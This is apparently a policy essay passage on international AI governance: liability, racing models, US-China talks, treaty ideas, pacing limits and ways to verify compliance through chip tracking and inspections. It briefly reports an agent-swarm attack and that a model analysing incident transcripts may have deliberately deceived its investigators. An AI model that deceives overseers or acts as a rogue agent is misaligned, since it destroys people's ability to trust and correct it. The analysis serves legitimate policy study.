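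A larger problem arises when the damage exceeds what the company owns. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets faces a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose only $10 billion, so its expected loss is $100 million. If a precaution costing $300 million would eliminate the risk, society should want the company to pay for it, but the company would expect to save money by declining. For a pandemic, the gap between the damage and the company's assets would be much wider.

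Compulsory insurance partly addresses the problem of developers that cannot pay for the harm they cause. An insurer that might have to pay has reason to inspect the developer, charge more for risky practices and refuse the worst customers. But insurers need records of past losses to set a price, and no such records exist for AI catastrophes. They also avoid risks that could produce thousands of claims at once, such as a flaw in one widely used model. Policies also have limits, and an insurer has no financial reason to prevent losses above the limit.

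Each American nuclear operator must buy about $500 million of private insurance per site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total cover to roughly $16 billion. This gives every company a reason to worry about the others' safety. Frontier AI developers could set up a similar fund, though with five to eight members it would be smaller, and an accident at one company might bankrupt several. The nuclear scheme also caps what the industry pays, which leaves the public to bear any losses above the cap.

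The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed another remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Because courts cannot collect for a catastrophe after it happens, they would add punitive damages in smaller cases where the same conduct could have caused one. A company that lost control of its agents and did $10 million in damage might then pay for the much larger harm it had risked, early enough for the penalty to change behaviour. But a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen, and experts disagree enormously about that chance. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. That would limit them to about $90 million in this example, less than the $100 million that the early release was worth.

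## Coordination between countries and between companies

A government can only punish companies within its reach, but several of the risks from AI cross borders. People anywhere can download an open-weight model within hours of its release, and a pathogen or a self-copying hacking agent would spread between countries regardless of their licensing rules. Companies can also move to a country without AI rules, where they could train models and use them internally even without local customers. Any products they sold in the EU or the American states would still be subject to the laws there.

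Countries have the same reason to race as companies do, since a country that slows its own developers bears the disadvantages alone and may fall behind.

### A two-country example

Suppose two countries, A and B, each decide whether to restrain their developers or let them race. The table gives A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
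| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains its developers, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose the countries sign an agreement, and a country that cheats is caught with probability d. Once one is caught, both go back to racing and get 1. The average payoff from cheating is

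4 × (1 − d) + 1 × d = 4 − 3d

Restraint pays when 3 is at least 4 − 3d, so d must be at least one third.

This assumes that the other country keeps its word, that both countries care only about average payoffs, that inspectors never raise a false alarm, and that inspectors catch a cheating country before its lead becomes decisive. The minimum d also depends heavily on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 10, d would have to be at least 7/9, or about 78%. If mutual racing were worth −5 because it could end in disaster, a d of 1/9 would be enough, although a threat to resume such a race would be harder to believe.

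Detection doesn't remove the need for trust, because if B is going to cheat anyway, A still does better by cheating too. Let q be the chance, in A's view, that B will comply. Restraint is then A's better choice only if

q ≥ (1 − d) ÷ 2d

When d is one third, A must be certain that B will comply. When d is 50%, A needs to think there is at least a 50% chance that B will comply, and when d is 80%, a 12.5% chance is enough. Countries that trust each other very little therefore have good reason to pay for much better detection than the minimum.

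Real rivals interact repeatedly, and Dasdan notes that this can sustain cooperation if they are patient and can detect and punish breaches well enough. Repetition helps less with AI if one country could gain a lead that the other never closes, because there would be no later round in which to punish it. Dasdan also compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical arms control and finds that the conditions for coordination are worse for AI on most of eight dimensions. A computer has checked the paper's proofs and arithmetic, but the comparison rests on one author's judgement.

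### How racing affects safety

The example treats restraint as all or nothing, but *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, lets each team choose a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability s. The model also includes enmity, e, which ranges from 0, where a team likes a rival's safe victory as much as its own, to 1, where it thinks that victory is as bad as a disaster.

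Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by Δ. The other team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The leader can therefore afford to be careful, without tempting its rival to overtake, up to

s = Δ ÷ e

With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%.

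In the model, extra teams can increase the danger. More surprisingly, information can too, because a team that knows it is slightly behind knows how much safety to sacrifice to win. This is a problem for anyone who wants developers to publish their progress, and OpenAI has acknowledged a version of it. When it released its internal measurements in November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that they gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). But the model has one winner and no agreements, so it leaves out the main reason for publishing, which is to make an agreement possible.

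### What countries have built so far

Sharing scientific evidence is the easiest form of cooperation, because governments can accept the same evidence without promising to act on it. The International AI Safety Report has an advisory panel with representatives of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, and states that it endorses no particular policy. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies limited to non-military AI: a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. These bodies can provide evidence that a small country could not gather alone, though they have no power to make large countries act on it.

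A series of summits has produced promises from countries and companies. At the first, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risks. At Seoul in 2024, 16 companies signed safety commitments, and governments set up a network of AI safety institutes to share information about testing, as Open Philanthropy recounts. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold. These commitments probably helped safety frameworks spread, but each company chose its own threshold and faced no penalty for changing it. The United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in 2025. The summits' official title has changed from "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley to "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi in February 2026.

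The institutes' network has run joint tests, including tests of how models behave in different languages. China was not a founding member. The network does not require mutual recognition, in which governments accept each other's test results. American and European drug regulators already recognize each other's factory inspections, so a manufacturer does not have to host both. A similar arrangement for AI would save scarce testers a lot of work, but the countries would first have to agree on what a good test is. They would also have to stop developers from taking every model to the most lenient institute. America's classified hacking benchmark would be a difficult test to start with, because foreign officials could not tell what a pass meant.

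Most shared standards are voluntary, such as the G7's reporting questionnaire. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a binding treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It lets each country decide how to apply its principles to private companies, exempts national security, and provides no inspectors. It could improve how governments use AI in courts or welfare offices, but it sets no limits on training frontier models.

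No country has accepted an international limit on how capable a civilian model may be, and no worldwide body can inspect a developer. The nearest equivalent is the EU's AI Office, which can demand access to foreign companies' models on behalf of 27 countries. Its leverage depends on those companies wanting to sell in the EU, so it would do little to restrain a military laboratory.

### The talks between the United States and China

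Any limit on frontier AI would need both the United States and China. They held their first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States that month, they agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House called the technology "super intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the two sides would speed up work on military crisis communications.

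Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is broader than Xi's 2024 understanding with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean choosing every target or approving a plan days in advance, and an outsider would struggle to check either.

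The incident channel could be useful if an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network, because a quick warning might stop Beijing from mistaking an accident for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1971 to notify each other of accidents that could set off a nuclear weapon. Yet a day before the Shenzhen meetings began, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The channel may also depend on better domestic reporting rules, since a government can only pass on what it knows, and California decided that the Hugging Face attack fell below its threshold for a report.

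Trump's position limits how far the talks can go. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when he agreed to the channel, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A week later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had turned down appeals for closer cooperation.

### Treaty proposals

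Robert Trager and co-authors proposed in 2023 that an international body should certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether each country's rules met a minimum standard, and members would refuse to buy AI products from uncertified countries or sell them the inputs needed to make AI. Aviation already works partly this way. The 2025 paper that proposed licensing in stages, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed adding a non-proliferation agreement under which only certified countries could import advanced chips. This would give countries a strong reason to join while a few allies control the chip supply, but it would have less effect on a country that could make its own chips.

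Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone, drafted a much stricter agreement in 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The low limit leaves a safety margin in case algorithms improve, but it would forbid training models weaker than many already on sale. Governments would accept such a limit only if they shared the institute's view of the danger.

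*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that states can constrain the process of developing and deploying frontier AI in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited. A practical advantage of rules about process is that an inspector can determine whether a company ran a required test before training continued, even if scientists disagree about how dangerous the finished model is. But, as with compliance reviews, the required steps may be inadequate.

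Most of these proposals borrow from arms control, where the record is mixed.

| | Nuclear: Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Chemical: Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bargain** | Five states keep their weapons for now; the rest give them up and get help with civilian nuclear technology | All members give up the weapons | All members give up the weapons |
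| **Inspectors** | Yes | Yes | None |
| **Successes** | Most countries never built a bomb | Members had destroyed all declared stockpiles by 2023 | Made the weapons illegitimate |
| **Failures** | Missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991; North Korea left and tested a bomb | Syria hid part of its stockpile | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |

The biological weapons convention is the clearest warning against relying on promises alone. Choosing between the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as models is harder. A cap on AI at today's level would resemble the nuclear treaty, because the leading countries would keep their advantage, and the rest would reasonably ask for something in return, such as cheap access to the best models. An equal ban looks fairer, but frontier AI would be harder to give up than chemical weapons, because it earns money for its developers, while armies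 had found chemical weapons of limited use.

Treaties can also take too long to negotiate. Diplomats set up a working group on the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1980, and the treaty took effect in 1997. At that pace, an AI treaty negotiated from 2026 would take effect in the 2040s. Narrow agreements, such as notice of very large training runs, are more likely to be ready in time to be useful.

### Limits proposed by the companies

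Some developers now argue that they need limits sooner than governments are likely to agree on them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote in September that AI was increasingly building its own successors and that the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. Within 6 to 12 months, he feared, such a swarm might take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His plan has three steps:

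1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step and has begun working with embedded evaluators. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and wanted the United States to negotiate with China while keeping its export controls. The race model's formula shows the tension between negotiating and keeping the controls. Chip controls may increase the American lead, Δ, which allows more caution, but they may also increase enmity, e. If both rose in the same proportion, the leader could be no more cautious than before.

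Pachocki then suggested a way to measure the limits. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that he chose perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, if the model gave the token that actually came next a probability p each time, then

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Developers measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text.

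On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to show its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The proposal is closer to an invitation to negotiate than to an agreement because it lacks key terms. As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the two executives did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

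Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to collaborate, but gave three objections to using loss as the limit: it misses much of what makes models capable, companies could game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss does not measure the effects of this second stage of training, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could also easily make its model look weaker by reporting results on unusually difficult text. At a minimum, everyone would have to use the same secret text and count tokens in the same way.

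Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of how much progress a perplexity cap would miss. Open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved on a combined capability index, at 52% of the speed of the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35–75%). If the same held for closed models, which Ivanov calls far from certain, two years under a cap would still bring about one year's normal progress. The cap would slow progress substantially but would hardly limit how capable AI becomes. Perplexity has an advantage over a compute threshold because it also reflects better pretraining methods that need fewer operations. The limits would still need other measurements alongside perplexity, which Pachocki's proposal allows.

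### Competition law

Companies that agree to slow down may be breaking competition law, which forbids rivals to agree to produce less or innovate more slowly. Authorities have applied it to safety technology. In 1969 the US government sued the main American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

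AI companies could answer that their agreements would make products safer, not dirtier as those agreements did. That defense may fail in the United States. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a justification for suppressing competition, in a case where an engineers' society had defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous.

Pachocki's version reduces the antitrust risk because each developer would adopt the limits individually. Companies may lawfully make the same choice independently, but a court can infer an agreement if their promises depend on one another, as they would in a pause that no company would make alone. Sharing safety research and test methods is much less risky than agreeing on release dates or the size of training runs.

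Amodei accepts that some useful coordination is "legally challenging" and needs government support. Congress could set the limit, so that companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal. A faster option is the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements and gives participants a defence against competition claims. The government would also be an obvious candidate for the referee that Altman and Brockman left out.

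### The case against coordination

Some governments object in principle to giving an international body authority over their technology. In 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN that the United States rejected any attempt at centralised control of AI. Supporters can reply that signing a treaty is an exercise of sovereignty, and that a state can usually leave. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, requires only three months' notice of withdrawal. This right makes it easier for states to join, but it also weakens the agreement, because states can use it to leave, as North Korea did.

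Coordination could also concentrate power. A limit written by today's leading companies might protect them from newcomers, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself when Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a good reason for legislatures to set the limits and apply them to the leaders first, though doing so would do less to address fears about a world body that could shut down data centres. The IAEA avoids that danger by reporting violations to the UN Security Council instead of punishing them itself, but any of the council's five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a response.

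Delaying AI also harms people who would have benefited from it sooner. Amodei, who favours slowing down, mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. As a rough calculation, suppose AI would bring equal benefits every year for 50 years, and a one-year delay would lose one year of them. The delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of losing everything by at least about two percentage points. Nobody can measure such a reduction reliably, so people who agree on the arithmetic can still disagree about the policy. A one-year limit on new frontier models would lose less than a full year of benefits if hospitals and laboratories could keep using existing models.

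Mistrust remains even when both sides want an agreement. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, and American and Chinese officials would each expect something similar from the other country. The two-country example suggests that an agreement can survive such suspicion if inspectors catch most cheating in time. For AI, that would mean finding a secret training run before it produced a decisive lead.

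## Checking compliance with an international agreement

Inspectors looking for a secret training run would want to know where a country's advanced chips are and what they are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into four tasks. Inspectors check that the country's declarations about its computing are accurate, that the declared models follow the agreed rules, that known data centres run no undeclared jobs, and that the country has no hidden data centres. A country that wanted to cheat would choose whichever task the inspectors did worst, so close monitoring of known data centres would achieve little if nobody looked for hidden ones.

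### Traces of a large training run

Developers can estimate a run's compute from the chips it uses, and inspectors can reverse the calculation. At 40% of an H100's peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

A training run of this size would need about 32,000 chips for 90 days, or 8,000 chips for a year. At $30,000 each, 32,000 chips would cost nearly $1 billion, and with their servers and cooling they would draw roughly 45 megawatts. The purchase records, shipments and large electricity connection would all be evidence of the run. It would also involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini.

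But 32,000 chips are a small share of what a large country owns or rents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A 90-day run on 32,000 chips would need just over 1% of them. If inspectors undercounted by 5%, they would miss 140,000 chips, enough for four such runs at once.

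Better algorithms make the problem harder. If they halved the compute needed every year, then after three years the same model could be trained on 4,000 chips in 90 days, so inspectors would have to watch much smaller clusters. A training run at the 10^24 FLOP limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty draft would take 90 days on 320 chips, or about five years on 16 chips, which helps explain the draft's 16-chip threshold for monitoring.

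Developers can also increasingly spread one run over several data centres, so no single site has to stand out. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would therefore track chips and their supply chain instead of relying on finding secret buildings. Older chips are harder to track because companies bought them before anyone kept a register. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, is about a third as fast as the H100, so the run would take around 100,000 of them, though that many would be conspicuous. An agreement must also define which chips count. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether consumer graphics chips could be used to violate an agreement.

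Baker and colleagues accept that no limit on compute or capability can hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to make sure governments understand the newest capabilities, and can use them for defence, before those capabilities spread.

### Locating the chips

According to Scher and Thiergart, physical inspections could begin immediately if countries allowed them. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspections as deployable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors could start counting new chips at the factory, since only a few companies make advanced ones, and then check random samples until the chips were destroyed.

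A less intrusive method measures how quickly a chip answers a signal from a trusted server. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. Such a reply to a server in Singapore could show that a chip was not in mainland China, which is more than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply would be inconclusive, because ordinary network traffic also causes delays. The chip must also prove its identity with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart consider protecting that key the main security problem. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes the method as novel but not invasive, and on-site inspection as established but invasive.

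### Six layers of verification

Inspectors cannot tell from a chip's location what it is computing. Baker and colleagues therefore group the more promising methods into six layers, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks.

| Layer | What it observes | What it needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The code, data and models that a chip runs | Chips that are secure even against their owner | Limited versions on sale; probably not secure against a state |
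| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Devices both sides trust; new hardware for the strongest version | Research |
| Analogue sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Sensors, and a trusted computing centre for repeating work | Research, though existing chips could be fitted with them |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | Legal protection and regular contact with inspectors | Could start soon; reliability unclear |
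| Interviews | Inconsistencies between staff accounts | Access to staff and an agreed list of questions | Could start soon; reliability unclear |
| National intelligence | Communications, computer networks and human sources | Capable agencies, but no consent | Already in use; hard for other countries to check |

Security features inside the chips would give inspectors the most direct view of how the chips are used. A chip with secure boot starts only with approved basic software, which could then keep a signed record of the chip's work. Confidential computing would let inspectors run agreed tests on that record without reading it. But the country under inspection has physical control of the chips and may have made them. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of several leading companies' products.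 Replacing 4 million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

Network taps would avoid some of this by using separate devices. A tap records a sample of the data moving between chips, and inspectors check whether it fits the work the country declared. The strongest version would need redesigned hardware, because manufacturers often build the fastest connections into the same package as the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring only the link between a data centre and the outside world. A device would store the time and a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the data change) of everything that passed. If inspectors asked later, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the fingerprints.

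Scher and Thiergart describe a similar device, a secure processor attached to each AI chip that could save snapshots of the chip's memory. In 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. They also suggest connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions, because a page of text takes up only a few kilobytes, but they could not efficiently join a larger training run. Chips in a training run constantly exchange updates to the model, and one full update for a model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes. Restricting the links this way looks like one of the better near-term options, since it needs only small changes to existing technology and inspectors would not have to read any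 code.

With analogue sensors, inspectors estimate the chips' total computation and subtract what the country declared. Suppose a data centre runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days. If the estimate is 10% off, 900,000 chip-days could go unaccounted for, almost a third of what a training run of 10^26 operations needs. Sensors therefore suit agreements that can tolerate fairly large errors.

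Sensors also cannot show that a declaration is true, so inspectors would repeat random pieces of the declared training on computers they trust. If 5% of the pieces were false and inspectors could recognise them, repeating 50 pieces would give about a 92% chance of finding at least one false one (1 − 0.95^50). However, the same training code can give slightly different numbers on different hardware, so inspectors have to allow some mismatch, and Baker and colleagues want further tests for results that only look genuine.

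Whistleblower programmes work better when more people know about a violation. If 100 people know and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 63%. With ten people it is about 10%. These chances are not independent in practice, because a government that frightens one employee probably frightens the others too. Automation may also reduce the number of people who know. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could train AI systems that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Somebody could undo that training, but that person might then report the violation.

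Interviews can catch people who would never volunteer information but who cannot keep a false story consistent. The paper proposes limiting interviews to a narrow set of agreed questions to protect unrelated secrets. It does not recommend research on better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

National intelligence agencies can look for violations in another country without its permission, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. However, other governments may be unable to check an intelligence agency's claims, which can be badly wrong, as American claims about Iraqi weapons were in 2003.

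If each of the six layers had an independent 50% chance of detecting a violation, together they would detect it 98% of the time, which would be enough even for countries that trust each other very little. The real figure would be lower, because a state that can silence its engineers weakens several layers at once. But the layers also support one another. For example, tampering with chips requires skilled people, any of whom might reveal the violation.

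### Checks on models in use

An agreement might also restrict what people do with a model after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use. The scale runs from "currently deployable" through "near-term" (roughly two to three years) and "requires R&D" (five to ten years) to "speculative". Fifteen of the 20 rely on technology that major providers already use commercially.

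Ansari finds none of the 20 methods adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, and a top rating means only that the underlying technology exists. The methods work best when the company providing the model cooperates and the risk comes from the user, so they are more useful for domestic regulation than for a treaty. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater repeated seven of them, agreed on five and was more cautious on the other two.

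Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights in one highly secure, closely monitored data centre. This would help with models that a country had declared, but not with models that inspectors didn't know existed.

### Access without exposing secrets

Almost every check works better with more access, but a country will not admit inspectors who could steal its best model. Model weights are much more like a trade secret than like routine data, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a scheme might be reasonable for road traffic data but impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula.

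One way to check compliance is to test models in a small computing centre that both sides guard. The inspectors supply and protect the machines, so they can trust the results. The country under inspection controls what leaves the building, so it can bring in a complete model for testing and let out only a verdict. A pass or fail is one bit of information, while the weights of a 400-billion-parameter model take up about 6.4 trillion bits.

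This arrangement works well for tests that inspectors can write in advance. If they find something unexpected, they will want to ask more questions, and each answer reveals a little more information. Human auditors also remember what they see. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents could eventually investigate and then have their memories erased, though they do not know when such agents would be reliable enough. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a reason for caution, because METR could not rule out that the model analysing the transcripts had deliberately deceived it.

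A sensor used to verify compliance might contain a hidden means of spying, so both sides would need to examine the designs and take apart a random sample of the devices. Some proposals call for chips that stop working unless they receive regular approval. These would enforce an agreement as well as check it, but whoever controlled the approvals could shut down a rival's AI industry. Requiring several parties to consent to a shutdown would reduce this risk, but it would also make a justified shutdown slower.

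### Comparison with nuclear safeguards

The IAEA keeps accounts of declared nuclear material and supports them with inspections, remote cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. Much of this would apply to AI, because inspectors can count chips, and the factories that make advanced ones are few and hard to build. Countries have also accepted more sensitive disclosures than a list of data centres seems to be. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

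Inspectors have to detect quite different things under an AI agreement than under a nuclear one. To make a bomb from declared plutonium, a state must remove about 8 kilograms of it from its declared location, whereas it can break an AI agreement without moving any chips. Nuclear work also leaves particles that inspectors can find on a surface years later, but a finished training run leaves no such residue on the chips. If nobody monitored the chips during the run, inspectors depend on records and witnesses. Even a thorough yearly visit could come months after a 90-day run had ended.

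AI inspectors could presume, as in nuclear practice, that a state that refuses to cooperate has something to hide. Otherwise, a state could conceal a violation by refusing only the inspection that would reveal it.

### Evidence from chip smuggling

American export controls have been a large, unplanned test of how well governments can track chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's computing power and would be enough for 20 of the 90-day runs at once. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. Ranges this wide would be useless for enforcing a limit that 32,000 chips could break.

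The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. Investigators opened a case in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed in person that June, according to a statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to the company the same month. Yet Stanciuc (2026) reports that Bloomberg found Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

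Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long denied that smugglers were getting the company's chips into China, but on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he also said Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look into some of the chips at its data centres. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls. That may be true, but a manufacturer can follow the rules and still lose track of its products, so inspectors would also need buyers' records.

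Even a perfect location check would miss customers who use chips remotely from another country. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman cites reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. An agreement would therefore have to cover who rents computing power as well as who owns it.

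Trade records are an inexpensive way to find suspicious shipments. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but does not prove it, because countries can record the same shipment differently. Such gaps also appear in trade records only after the chips have moved.

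Electronic tracking would be faster. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies to verify chips' locations through inspections, the companies' own attestations or signals from the chips. An industry association that includes Nvidia called these requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster recalled Nvidia's representatives privately telling him, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). On 30 November Nvidia began requiring newer cloud companies outside the United States to run its tracking software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses signal delays, among other data, and covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia had shipped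 7 million chips of its two latest generations by October 2025, according to Epoch AI, so most are not tracked by this system. The software makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible, but a system that works with willing customers may not work against a government trying to defeat it.

The record of chip smuggling may make a treaty look harder to verify than it would be, because American officials have been trying to track chips without China's help. If China joined an agreement, inspectors could visit its data centres and factories. They would still need a complete initial list of chips, and owners of smuggled chips would have a strong reason to leave them off it. An amnesty for chips declared by a certain date could help, though it would reward companies that had broken the law.

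### What could start now

Countries could already declare their largest clusters, admit inspectors to count the chips, install cameras, protect whistleblowers and compare trade records. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements, and that serious effort could make rules on data-centre AI verifiable within a few years. Scher and Thiergart warn that most of the methods they reviewed still need years of research. The two positions are compatible because, as Scher and Thiergart point out, physical access can often replace missing technology. Countries that want an agreement soon would have to accept more intrusive inspections.

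The main research problems are making hardware secure against its owner, matching network data to declared work, and building computing centres that both rivals trust. Baker and colleagues recommend starting with pilot projects, then having the best available experts try to defeat the equipment before mass production. They list $4.1 million in grants for one family of devices in 2024 and an expected $2–10 million for related work in 2025, around 1% of the cost of the chips for one large training run. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using export enforcement as a test bed, which would be useful even if no treaty followed.

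A first agreement would also be easier to check if it covered only very large training runs. A run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 320,000 chips, or 11% of China's estimated supply, for 90 days. If inspectors missed 5% of that supply, those chips would need almost seven months to complete the run, which would give whistleblowers and intelligence agencies more time to discover it.
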